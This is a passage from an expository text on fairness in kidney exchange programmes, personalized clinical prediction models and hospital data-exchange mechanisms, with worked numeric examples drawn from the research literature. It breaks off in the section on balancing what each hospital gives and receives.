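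Serving her costs one transplant in four. Economists call this relative loss the price of fairness, a measure that Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced in 2011:

```
price of fairness = (most transplants possible - transplants under the fair rule)
                    / most transplants possible

                  = (4 - 3) / 4 = 25%
```

Priority costs nothing under two-way swaps, so the price appears only once a programme allows larger exchanges or chains.

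### Strict priority or extra weight

In *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014) worked out how much giving priority to highly sensitized patients would reduce the number of transplants. These patients made up about 60% of the US national pilot's pool, compared with 17% of adults on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys.

They proposed two rules. Under strict priority, the programme finds the largest number of highly sensitized patients that any set of exchanges could serve, then picks the set with the most transplants among those that serve that many. A softer version requires only a chosen share of that number. Under the weighted rule, a transplant for a highly sensitized patient counts as 1 + β transplants. In the five-pair pool, the three-way cycle then counts as 3 + β and the two swaps count as 4, so patient 5 gets a kidney only if β is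 more than 1.

The weighted rule is easier to compute because it only changes the weights in the integer program. Strict priority adds a condition on the match as a whole, so fast solvers can't use their usual shortcut for finding promising cycles. UNOS, which ran the pilot, already used a form of the weighted rule, and a committee set the points.

Dickerson and colleagues proved that, in a large model pool without chains, strict priority for highly sensitized patients reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%. The programme can serve nearly all of these patients without losing any transplants by choosing them over easier-to-match patients with the same blood types. The exception is O–AB pairs, since swapping one with an AB–O pair uses up a pair that could have produced three transplants. The 6% bound is for a population in which type AB is as common as type A. With US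 blood types, the bound is about 1.5%.

But the model gives every highly sensitized patient the same fixed chance of being compatible with any donor of suitable blood type, so in a large pool such a patient has many options. Real pools are smaller and have fewer possible matches. Across the pilot's first 73 match runs, from October 2010 to August 2013, strict priority reduced the number of transplants by 4.1% on average, or about half a transplant per run. Roughly half the runs had no reduction, but the worst had a reduction of a third.

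Those figures assume that every planned transplant goes ahead. When the researchers instead gave some transplants a good chance of going ahead and most a very poor one, strict priority eliminated nearly all the expected benefit in some runs. The rule forced the programme to pick exchanges that included a highly sensitized patient even if they were almost certain to fail.

### A rule that caps the loss

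McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) proved in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* that both rules can lose almost all the possible transplants. Suppose an unattached donor could either start a chain of ten transplants among easy-to-match patients or give to one highly sensitized patient whose own donor matches nobody. Strict priority chooses the single patient, and so does the weighted rule if she counts for more than ten others. The programme then loses nine of the ten possible transplants, and with longer chains the loss approaches 100%.

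This is a worst case. They found that in the large model pool, adding unattached donors never raises the bound on the price of fairness, and that the price falls to zero when there is more than one such donor for every eight pairs.

Their own rule lets policymakers limit the loss in advance by choosing a number, Δ. The rule scores each possible match by comparing the number of highly sensitized patients served (H) with the number of other patients served (L).

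| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| L is larger than H by more than Δ | L + H − Δ |
| L and H differ by at most Δ | 2H |
| H is larger than L by more than Δ | L + H + Δ |

The programme picks the match with the highest score. If several matches in the middle row tie, it picks the one with the largest L. In the five-pair pool, the two swaps have H = 0 and L = 4, and the three-way cycle has H = 1 and L = 2. The swaps win by 3 to 2 if Δ is 1, but the cycle wins by 2 to 1 if Δ is 3.

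The score never differs from the total number of transplants by more than Δ, so the winning match can be at most 2Δ transplants short of the maximum. Setting Δ at a tenth of the maximum therefore caps the loss at 20%.

McElfresh and Dickerson tested the rules on 314 real pools from the national programme. Their own rule stayed within the 20% cap, but it sometimes gave highly sensitized patients nothing when planned transplants were unlikely to go ahead. Under strict priority, the worst-case loss grew steadily as transplants became less likely to go ahead, even in the softest version they tried, which guarantees highly sensitized patients only a tenth of what they could get. In the hardest pools, a programme can't guarantee both a minimum for these patients and a maximum overall loss.

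### Selection ratios for any number of groups

These rules require somebody to decide which patients come first. Sun, Todo and Walsh (2021), in *Fair Pairwise Exchange among Groups*, instead treat all groups alike, whether a group consists of similar pairs or of one hospital's pairs. They consider only two-way swaps. Each group has a lower and an upper target, and its selection ratio measures how far it has got from one to the other:

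```
selection ratio = (patients served - lower target) / (upper target - lower target)
```

A match is fair if it makes the smallest ratio among the groups as large as possible.

The result depends on the targets. An obvious choice is zero for the lower target and the size of the group for the upper one, so that the ratio is the share of the group served. This can conflict with individual rationality. In the earlier three-pair line, hospital A's pairs a1 and a2 can swap with each other, and a2 can also swap with b1, hospital B's only pair. Swapping a1 with a2 gives A and B ratios of 1 and 0, while swapping a2 with b1 gives them 1/2 and 1. The second swap is the fair one, but it gives hospital A one transplant when A could have arranged two alone.

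Sun and colleagues compared six choices of targets and proved that only one always avoids such conflicts. It sets a group's upper target at the most patients the group gets in any maximum matching, and the lower target at the number the group could match on its own. On the seven-pair line, hospital A has a lower target of 2 and an upper target of 4, and hospital B has targets of 2 and 3. Leaving out one of A's pairs gives ratios of 1/2 for A and 1 for B. Leaving out one of B's gives 1 for A and 0 for B, so the rule leaves out one of A's.

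Their algorithm tries a ratio, turns it into a quota for each group, and checks whether any matching meets all the quotas. If one does, it tries a higher ratio, and if none does, it tries a lower one, halving the range each time. It then checks whether some matching also gives every group what it could arrange alone. If so, the algorithm enlarges that matching to a maximum one, and everyone already matched still gets a kidney. The procedure is fast, but it would not carry over directly to three-way exchanges, where enlarging a matching can mean dropping someone already matched.

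### Equal chances for individual patients

A group can reach its target even if the same member misses out every time. Individual fairness compares patients directly, without grouping them first.

The egalitarian lottery did this for two-way swaps, and *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* (Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to three-way exchanges and short chains. A pool usually has many maximum matches, and a programme normally carries out whichever one its solver finds first. That choice can depend on the order in which staff entered the pairs. Simulated pools of 70 based on Canadian data had an average of 616,120 maximum matches, which served 2,750 different sets of patients.

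The method lists the matches that serve the most patients and draws one by lottery, with probabilities that make patients' chances as equal as possible. In a small example, three matches tie for the maximum. One serves patients 1, 2 and 3, another serves 2, 3 and 4, and the last serves 3, 4 and 6. Tossing a coin between the first and the last guarantees patient 3 a transplant and gives patients 1, 2, 4 and 6 a 50% chance each.

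The table compares this lottery with strict priority in simulated pools of 70, this time based on US data.

| How the programme chooses | Share of highly sensitized patients served | Transplants |
|---|---|---|
| First maximum match the solver finds | 46% | 24.3 |
| Lottery over maximum matches | 49% | 24.3 |
| Strict priority for highly sensitized patients | 58% | 23.7 |

The lottery doesn't reduce the number of transplants, but it does little for highly sensitized patients as a group. The three-point gain is small compared with the variation between pools. The lottery also can't help a patient like patient 5 in the five-pair pool, because the only maximum match leaves her out. A programme can give her a chance only if it sometimes accepts fewer transplants.

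Farnadi and colleagues found that 98–99% of patients in the pools of 70 had some chance of a transplant if the lottery could include matches with one transplant fewer than the maximum. This added about 12% of the patients, but only about 1% were highly sensitized. So most of the patients whom maximization excludes would not benefit from a rule that favours the highly sensitized.

Chang and colleagues found similar results in their 25 pools drawn from the Alliance's data. In about half of the pools, giving up at most one transplant was enough to give a chance to every patient who belonged to some two-way or three-way exchange. With chains allowed, and without giving up any transplants, their fair lottery gave a one-in-five chance to patients whom an ordinary solver almost never chose.

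They also simulated a programme that receives new pairs every 30 days and allows three-way exchanges. The fair lottery cut the average wait of matched patients from 2.94 to 2.80 months, and the wait that one in ten exceeded from 8.03 to 7.46 months. The number of transplants did not change. Shuffling the problem before running the solver cut waiting times just as much, though in single runs it was less fair than the lottery. A programme that can't compute a fair lottery could therefore get much of the benefit by shuffling, which takes almost no effort.

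*Fairness Without Discrimination* proposes another way to avoid the heavy computation. Its model estimates how likely each pair is to be chosen when the programme ignores fairness, then sets each pair's priority based on that probability. In its tests, this made patients' chances much more equal without lowering the expected benefit in a single run or harming the programme over time.

### A condition borrowed from machine learning

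Neither kind of fairness accounts for traits that the law often protects, such as sex or race. These traits matter in kidney exchange because they are associated with blood type and sensitization. Women who have had children, for example, are more often highly sensitized.

Giving men and women the same overall chance of a transplant would create a new unfairness. Suppose a pool has 40 women, of whom 20 are highly sensitized, and 40 men, of whom 10 are. The programme serves 80% of the easy patients and 30% of the highly sensitized ones, whatever their sex, so it serves 22 women and 27 men. To equalize the totals by moving kidneys only among highly sensitized patients, the programme would have to raise the chance for women in that group to 42.5% and cut the chance for men in it to 5%.

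*Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025) therefore requires only that, among patients with the same level of sensitization, the chance of a transplant does not depend on the protected trait. The programme in the example already meets this condition.

The idea comes from calibration, a standard test of prediction models. A weak form of calibration requires that, among people with the same risk score, the outcome doesn't depend on their group. The equivalent in kidney exchange is that, among equally sensitized patients, getting a transplant doesn't depend on their group. A modeller adjusts the score to fit the outcomes, whereas an exchange programme takes sensitization as given and adjusts who gets a kidney.

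Perfect equality may be impossible in a small pool, so the programme sets a tolerance for the gap between groups at each level of sensitization. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing 0.5 by the size of either the smaller or the larger of the two groups being compared. They simulated pools with 80 white patients, eight of them highly sensitized, and 20 non-white patients, two of them highly sensitized. For the highly sensitized patients, dividing by the size of the smaller group allows a gap of 25 percentage points, and dividing by the size of the larger group allows a gap of about six.

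The looser version reduced the number of transplants by 0.7% and the stricter one by 6.3%. The 0.7% loss is less impressive because the looser version permits a large gap among highly sensitized patients. However, the researchers proved that the loss falls below 1% or disappears in very large pools with realistic blood types.

The condition corrects for differences in blood type between white and non-white patients, but not for any disadvantage that comes from sensitization. In the example, women would still get fewer transplants than men. To keep women from losing out because of past pregnancies, a programme would also need to give priority to highly sensitized patients.

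### Letting the public break ties

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public which patients should come first, and used their answers instead of drawing lots to choose between maximum matches.

They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked each to name four traits that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Age came up 80 times as a trait to consider and 10 times as one to ignore. The other popular traits were health-related behaviour (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). Far fewer people mentioned having dependents (18 to 5).

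They then showed 289 other people eight imaginary patients, who were aged 30 or 70, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. For each of the 28 possible pairs of patients, each person chose who should get a single kidney. The researchers used these answers to estimate a score for each patient, where the chance of choosing patient i over patient j is score i / (score i + score j). The table shows four of the eight patients.

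| Age | Drinking | Other health | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 70 | Frequent | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The programme first finds the maximum number of transplants, then picks the match with the highest total score among those that reach that number. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties because they never asked survey respondents to weigh, say, two young patients against three old ones.

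They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The programme matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. Every type of patient had about the same chance of getting a kidney without the scores, but with them the top type was nearly twice as likely to get one as the bottom type. Almost all of the change was among underdemanded pairs, because the programme matches most other pairs anyway. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made very little difference.

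Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these weights in a real exchange. The respondents may not represent the general public, and the study did not involve doctors, patients or donors. The instructions gave age as an example of a trait, which probably made respondents more likely to name it. They also judged patients with skin cancer in remission without expert advice on their prognosis.

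Some objections would remain even with a better survey. A single score for each type of patient hides disagreement among the people who answered, a problem that *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) addresses. The survey also asked about a waiting list, where patients simply receive a kidney, whereas each patient in an exchange brings a donor whose kidney goes to another patient.

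The larger objection is that the weights take chances away from underdemanded patients who are old or used to drink heavily, even though underdemanded patients already wait longest. The total number of transplants stays the same. If a lottery broke the same ties, these patients would have some chance in every run. With fixed weights, they lose every tie to somebody the public prefers, and they may keep losing for as long as they wait.

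## Prediction models that every group would choose to use

Patients give a clinic information about themselves, much as they bring donors to a kidney exchange programme. Many clinical scores rely on information that patients may not want to share. For example, the Denver HIV Risk Score uses a person's sexual practices, and SAPS II, a score for intensive care patients, uses whether they have AIDS. People who answer such questions presumably expect a more accurate prediction in return.

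### The two conditions

Developers train a generic model, written h_0, without these facts and a personalized model with them. The personalized model in effect contains a version for each group, such as women over 60, and h_g is the version for group g. Let R_g(h) be the error of model h on group g, meaning the share of the group's members for whom the prediction is wrong. A personalized model should meet two conditions:

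```
rationality:     R_g(h_g) <= R_g(h_0)     for every group g
envy-freeness:   R_g(h_g) <= R_g(h_g')    for every group g and every other group g'
```

Someone who leaves the questions blank should get the generic model, and someone who claims to belong to group g' gets that group's version. Rationality therefore means that no group does worse by sharing its information than by withholding it, which corresponds to individual rationality in kidney exchange. Envy-freeness means that no group does better by claiming to be another, which corresponds to strategy-proofness.

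*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) expresses both conditions as gains. The gain of model h over model h' for group g is R_g(h') − R_g(h), so a positive gain means h performs better for that group. Suppose a model is wrong about 15 in 100 women over 60 when they answer truthfully, 18 in 100 when they leave the questions blank, and 14 in 100 when they claim to be men. When they answer truthfully, their gain is three percentage points over the generic model, so rationality holds, but minus one point over the men's version, so envy-freeness fails.

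These conditions are easier to meet than their counterparts in kidney exchange. A patient's report to an exchange can change the whole match, whereas her answer to a clinic only determines which of the model's fixed versions she gets. Predictions also aren't scarce. If a clinic knew every group's error under every version, it could give each group the version with the lowest error. That would meet both conditions and also reduce the total number of mistakes, whereas a kidney exchange programme may lose transplants by protecting each hospital. The difficulty is that the clinic has to estimate the errors, often from very few people.

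### From favourable decisions to accurate predictions

The idea of envy-freeness comes from economics, where a division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) applied it to groups of people. Most earlier work on fairness in machine learning had aimed at parity, for example by requiring a bank to approve the same share of men and women for loans. Zafar and his co-authors objected that a bank can reach parity by turning down good applicants from one group without helping the other. They proposed that each group should instead get at least as many favourable decisions from its own model as it would from another group's. In their experiments, this allowed more accurate decisions than parity did.

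They measured a group's benefit by favourable decisions, such as loans. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) measured it by accuracy, which suits medicine better because a sick patient gains nothing from a prediction that she is healthy. The paper also added the comparison with the generic model, and justified the two conditions with the medical principles that doctors should do their best for patients and do no harm.

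David Parkes had earlier helped develop xCM, the matching rule for hospitals with long lists of pairs. But the 2019 paper cites no work on kidney exchange and builds on Zafar and colleagues, so the similarity between the two sets of conditions is not evidence that one came from the other.

### Separate models for separate groups

A made-up example from the 2019 paper shows how a single model can do worse than separate ones. Group A has 604 people and group B has 600, and the same features relate to the outcome in opposite ways in the two groups. The best model for either group is wrong about a third of its members. If developers train one model on everybody, group A's slight majority leads to group A's best model, which is wrong about two thirds of group B. Requiring equal accuracy for the two groups makes the model wrong about half of each. Training a separate model on each group's data,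 which researchers call decoupling, reduces the error to a third for both.

Decoupling meets both conditions on the training data if the software directly minimizes the number of mistakes. The software could have chosen the generic model or group A's model for group B, so neither can make fewer mistakes on group B's data than the model it chose. Most software instead minimizes a smoother quantity that is easier to compute, and then the conditions can fail even on the training data. Ustun and his co-authors therefore used integer programming, which exchange programmes also use to choose cycles, and often found the best model within minutes.

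The guarantee may not carry over to new patients, because a model trained on a small group can pick up accidental patterns. Ustun and colleagues proved that both conditions hold for new patients, except with some small chance of failure that the developers choose, if every group's own model does best in the training data and every group has at least this many people:

```
64 ln(candidate models) + 4 ln(2 x groups^2 / chance of failure)
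----------------------------------------------------------------
                     (smallest gain)^2
```

The smallest gain is the margin by which the group's own model outperforms the best alternative, either the generic model or another group's. With a million candidate models, six groups, a 10% chance of failure and a smallest gain of ten percentage points, each group needs about 91,000 people. If the smallest gain is five points, each group needs four times as many.

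The largest dataset in the paper has 62,916 people in total. The theorem gives a number of people that is always enough, but far fewer may be enough in practice, so it is more useful for showing what affects the number needed. The size of the gain affects it most. The number of groups barely changes the formula, but every extra attribute divides the same people into smaller groups.

### A tree that splits people only where it helps

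When there is little data, some groups may do better sharing a model. Ustun and his co-authors grow a tree and then prune it to choose which groups should share.

1. Start with the generic model for everyone.
2. Try splitting each current group by each attribute, such as sex or age, as long as enough people remain on both sides. Train a model for each part.
3. Keep the split with the lowest estimated risk of breaking either condition, save the tree, and repeat until no further split is possible.
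4. Test each saved tree on data set aside for the purpose. Discard the tree if any group does significantly worse with its own model than with the generic model or another model in the tree.
5. From the remaining trees, choose the one whose worst-off group has the lowest error, or the one that best meets some other goal.

A tree might end up with one model for young men, one for older men and one for all women. The tests still check young and older women separately, because a model that suits women on average could harm older women.

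The researchers compared their tree with Zafar and colleagues' method and with ordinary logistic regression (a standard statistical model), each of which used a separate model for every group. The table shows the number of comparisons in which a group did significantly worse on new data with its own model.

| What the model predicts | Groups | Failures, Zafar and colleagues | Failures, logistic regression | Failures, tree | Largest gain for a group, tree | Models in the tree |
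|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10.0 points | 9 |
| Sleep apnea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30.8 points | 2 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.2 points | 2 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 points | 4 |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14.4 points | 6 |

The sleep apnea result suggests that separating every group can be wasteful, since two models were enough for six groups and gave the largest gain in the table. Overall accuracy varied little between the methods, so most of the benefit went to particular small groups. The zeros in the tree's column mean only that the tests detected no harm, since a small group can be worse off without the difference being statistically significant.

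### Clinical models that harm some of their users

Suriyakumar and his co-authors examined the kind of model clinics more commonly use, a single logistic regression with one adjustment for sex and another for age. They trained one to screen 1,152 people for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

| Group | People | Error, generic model | Error, personalized model | Gain in points |
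|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

The personalized model makes about 12 fewer errors overall, but one or two more among men under 30 and about three more among women over 60. Both groups would have done better to withhold their age and sex. These differences are small and come from the training data, although the researchers report the same effects on test data.

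They then ran a larger study of six clinical datasets, training nine personalized models per dataset and holding back a fifth of the patients for testing. With the common kind of model, at least one group was significantly worse off in four datasets. The number rose to five when they judged models by how well the models ranked patients by risk, or by how reliable the risk estimates were.

No single remedy worked everywhere. Separate models for each group cut the overall error in the sleep apnea data by seven points, but one group's error rose by 7.8. In a dataset of heart patients, adding an adjustment for each combination of age and sex removed a harm to older men but created one for older women. Developers face a similar problem when a model can include only one of two medical tests. In one invented example, one test improves predictions only for group A and the other only for group B.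 Developers usually choose the test that leads to the fewest mistakes overall, which here is the one that helps group B, so group A gets no benefit from sharing its information.

The most detailed case concerned 2,066 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury who were receiving continuous dialysis. The model predicted whether they would die in intensive care, as 51% of them did, and it used sex and race as well as 78 medical features. It reduced error overall but made predictions significantly worse for Black men and for men who were neither Black nor white. The latter would have cut their error by 5.6 points by reporting a different race. (The paper's text and its table disagree on the exact gains, but agree on which groups lost.)

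Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest two repairs. A clinic can give the generic model to any group that the personalized model harms, so that no group does worse than it would with the generic model. It can also train a separate model for each group and use whichever of the three models works best for that group. In their study, the second repair cut the error for Black women by more than 30 percentage points, from above 50% with the personalized model.

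They argue that clinical models should include race only where there is evidence that it helps. Even then, race may stand in for social conditions that affect health, and a model that uses it can make differences between patients look unchangeable. If a model leaves race out, clinics would still need to record it to check the model's accuracy for each group, but they could tell patients that this is the only purpose.

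### Letting people opt in

*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why a model that uses more information can do worse for some groups. The example has 101 people in four groups, and everyone in a group has the same true answer.

| Group | People | Has the disease? | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalized model | Errors, opt-in |
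|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Older men | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Older women | 24 | No | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Young men | 27 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 | 0 |

The generic model doesn't use sex or age, so it predicts that nobody has the disease, which is right for 51 people. The personalized model adds points for being a woman and points for being older, and predicts disease above some threshold. To be right about young women and older men, it must add enough points for each trait to pass the threshold on its own. Older women get both sets of points, so the model wrongly predicts disease for them too. Any model of this form must get at least one group wrong, and older women are the smallest group, so the most accurate model is wrong about them.

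If people can choose between the two models, older women will choose the generic one and everyone will get a correct prediction. Young men get the same prediction from either model, so the clinic has no reason to ask them anything.

Joren and colleagues require their systems to give anyone who opts out predictions at least as accurate as the generic model's. Each further piece of information that people share must also make predictions more accurate on average for those who share it. They call this second condition incentive compatibility, but it is weaker than the one in kidney exchange. It makes a truthful answer better on average than a less complete truthful answer, but someone might still gain by giving a false one.

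The system can be as simple as a choice between two models. In the sequential version, it asks one question at a time and shows how much the answer should improve the prediction. To build this version, developers train many models on different groups and with different methods. They list the possible orders of questions and assign each possible set of answers the best model that needs no other information. They then remove any question whose answer doesn't reliably improve predictions. In a model for intensive-care patients, people with HIV who are over 30 learn that giving their age should cut the error by 21.5 points, while younger people with HIV gain nothing by giving theirs, so the clinic has no reason to ask them for it.

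The tests of these systems used logistic regression on six clinical datasets. The numbers in brackets are counts of groups that did significantly worse than with the generic model.

| Dataset | Error, ordinary personalized model | Error, choice of two models | Error, sequential system | Share of personal information requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 29.1% (1) | 28.9% (0) | 24.3% (0) | 58% |
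| Heart patients, several hospitals | 21.4% (1) | 21.6% (0) | 10.2% (0) | 83% |
| Heart patients, one hospital | 19.4% (3) | 19.2% (0) | 15.7% (1) | 92% |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% (1) | 37.0% (0) | 36.1% (0) | 75% |
| Lung cancer | 19.6% (4) | 19.5% (0) | 18.9% (0) | 58% |
| Intensive care | 20.4% (0) | 20.4% (0) | 11.1% (0) | 75% |

Letting people choose between two models eliminates the detected harm but hardly reduces the error. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes from having many models, which a clinic could use without offering anyone a choice. So the case for opting in depends more on consent and privacy than on accuracy. Joren and colleagues ran their experiments without human participants. They assumed that people share a fact whenever the system estimates a positive gain from it, and they left for future studies the question of how real patients would respond.

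Clinics sometimes fill in a blank answer by guessing it from the patient's other details. A patient who declines to give her age can then get the version for whatever age the software guesses instead of the generic model. In five of the six datasets, guessing made at least one group significantly worse off than the generic model did. Among heart patients at several hospitals, wrong guesses could raise a group's error by 4.6 points.

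An opt-in system also makes it harder to update the model. People who share their information may differ from people who don't, so developers who retrain on the answers they collect may get a distorted picture of some groups. Joren and colleagues suggest asking people separately whether they will share information to improve the system.

### Models trained without demographic data

All of these methods require data on each person's group during training, which privacy rules or anti-discrimination law may prevent. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds the groups instead. One model sorts people into groups by their other features, and each group has its own prediction model. The algorithm trains all the models together and rewards a sorting in which each group's model does better for that group than the generic model and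 the other groups' models. It tended to put most people in one group, so the method includes a penalty for unequal group sizes.

With two groups, the method was more accurate than the generic model on all five test datasets, by margins ranging from about half a percentage point for predicting violent rearrest to 3.5 points for predicting credit risk. It was also more accurate than separate models for groups based on a recorded trait such as race or sex. On the credit data, which has only 1,000 people, separate models for men and women were correct 65.9% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the generic model and 74.2% for the new method. A recorded trait can be a poor way to divide people when it doesn't match the differences that matter for the prediction.

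However, both conditions now apply to the groups that the algorithm finds. Black women, for instance, may be spread across those groups, and could then get worse predictions than the generic model would give them, even if the method satisfies both conditions. Cai and colleagues prove that the method does at least as well as dividing people by a recorded trait if the sorting model can reproduce that division exactly. Nothing guarantees that it can, and a clinic without demographic data can't check.

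### Would people tell the truth?

Suriyakumar and his co-authors state that if a model meets both conditions, each person would choose to report truthfully, because that gives the best expected accuracy. The conditions concern group averages, so this is correct for a person who knows nothing about herself except her group, but most people know more about themselves.

Suppose a sleep apnea model is used by 100 women over 60, and that 80 of them snore.

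| Women over 60 | Errors, women's version | Errors, men's version |
|---|---|---|
| 80 who snore | 8 | 24 |
| 20 who don't snore | 8 | 3 |
| All 100 | 16 | 27 |

As a group, these women do much better with their own version, so envy-freeness holds. But a woman who doesn't snore faces a 40% chance of a wrong prediction if she answers truthfully and a 15% chance if she claims to be a man. Strategy-proofness in kidney exchange is stricter than envy-freeness, because it covers each patient whatever she knows about the pool. A prediction model could match it only if no subgroup whose members could tell they belonged to it did better with another version. A model that made the best possible use of every feature in every group would meet this condition, but real models trained on limited data don't.

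Zafar and colleagues already noted that some members may not want what is best for their group, and left individual preferences to later work. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) describes their group condition as fundamentally different from envy-freeness, despite the similarity. Ustun and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they say that a majority of each group would prefer its own model. Two models usually agree about most people, who then have no reason to prefer either. If the group's own model makes fewer mistakes, the people it helps outnumber the people it harms, but both may be small minorities of the group.

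In Cai and colleagues' results with two groups, between 2% and 13% of people in the test data got a wrong prediction from their own group's model when the generic model or the other group's model would have been right.

People would find it hard to gain by lying about their group. A woman could enter her details into an online calculator twice, once as a woman and once as a man, but she wouldn't learn which prediction was right. To benefit, she would have to know how often each version is wrong about people like her, and clinics rarely publish error rates in such detail. People who want a favourable prediction rather than an accurate one could still gain by lying, since they can pick the answer they like.

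Sharing information may also have drawbacks. Joren and colleagues model each person as weighing these against the gain in accuracy, so somebody who fears that her HIV status will leak may withhold it even if sharing it would improve her prediction. Similarly, some hospitals stay out of a kidney exchange because joining is expensive, even though it would bring them more transplants. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore treat their conditions as a minimum, and warn clinics not to take meeting them as proof that patients consent.

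### How many people a test needs

A clinic that wants to promise every group a gain has to check even the smallest group. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) studied how reliable any such check can be. They define a model's benefit of personalization as the gain of the group that gains least, and ask whether data can distinguish a model that harms some group from one that helps every group by a given amount.

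Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so 19 attributes produce 524,288 groups. Dividing eight billion people among them would leave about 15,000 in each. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a reliable test needs more people in each group than there are groups. They proved that, without further assumptions about the data, nobody could reliably verify a gain for every group in this case, even with data on everyone in the world.

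Clinical models use far fewer attributes, but they also have far less data. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extended the analysis to groups of unequal size and to models that predict a quantity. For yes-or-no predictions and equal groups, they derived the fewest people each group must have before a test can be reliable:

```
people per group >= ln(1 + 4 x 2^k x (1 - 2v)^2) / ln(1 + gain^2)
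```

Here k is the number of attributes, and v is the highest acceptable error for the test, which is the average of its false alarm rate and its missed gain rate. With one attribute and an acceptable error of 25%, a test needs at least 11,000 people in each group to detect a gain of one percentage point, and at least 440 to detect a gain of five points. With 100 people in all, any test for a one-point gain has an error above 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the sleep apnea data, the group of women under 30 had 48 people.

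Some predictions are easier to test. Cornelis and colleagues used hospital records to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care, with and without their age and race. When the model predicted whether a patient would stay more than three days, adding age and race cut the overall error by about a quarter of a point but raised it by 2.2 points for non-white patients under 45. Even with 13,337 patients, any test for a gain of 0.2 points in every group would be wrong at least 40% of the time. This limit did not apply to a comparable test when the model predicted the length of stay itself, because a number of days carries more information than a yes or no.

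If the data can't settle whether a question helps a group, the method's default determines whether the question is kept. Ustun and colleagues' tree keeps a separate model unless a test finds significant harm, so a clinic using it would keep asking the question. Joren and colleagues' system drops a question unless a test finds a significant gain, so with the same data the clinic would stop asking. For something like HIV status, dropping the question seems the better default, because patients would otherwise give up some privacy for a benefit that nobody can demonstrate.

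## Institutions that exchange training data without money

A clinic with records from only 48 women under 30 can't reliably tell whether a personalized model helps them, but many clinics together might. Hospitals therefore have good reason to pool their data, and the obstacles resemble those in kidney exchange. The law may stop hospitals from selling patient records, as *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) points out. Hospitals may also withhold some of their clinical trial data if they doubt that others will give them the same access in return, according to *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2024).

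Federated learning lets several institutions train a model together without sharing their records. Each institution trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them and returns the updated model.

Unlike kidneys, data can be copied almost for free and used by many people at once, as *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) explains. If every hospital shared its data with all the others, each would get the best model available. But collecting records costs money, sharing them can mean giving up a competitive advantage, and a hospital that contributes a lot may object to getting little in return.

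### Balancing what each hospital gives and gets

*Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing*, by Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues (2024), deals with the first of these problems. The paper presents its work in the same framework as Shapley and Scarf's housing market, with data instead of houses, and cites both the kidney clearing algorithm of Abraham and colleagues and *Mix and Match*.

In this design, each hospital has a dataset and a prediction task. A trusted clearinghouse can train any hospital's model on any combination of datasets, and it returns only the trained model. It measures how much the extra data improved the model and divides the credit among the hospitals that supplied the data, for example by the Shapley value. Countries can also use the Shapley value to divide transplants.

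Suppose hospital A is large and hospitals B and C are small. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each hospital's model gains from the others' data.

| Model | Gain from one other dataset | Gain from both | Credit for the gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 3 from B's, or 3 from C's | 4 | B 2, C 2 |
| B's | 7 from A's, or 3 from C's | 8 | A 6, C 2 |
| C's | 7 from A's, or 3 from B's | 8 | A 6, B 2 |

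A's data add 7 points to B's model if they arrive before C's and 5 if they arrive after, so A's credit is the average, 6.

If everybody shares everything, the gains add up to 20 points. But A's data are worth 12 points to the others, and A gets only 4 in return. Bhaskara and his co-authors require each hospital to receive as much as it gives:

```
average gain a hospital receives  =  average credit it earns from the other hospitals
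```

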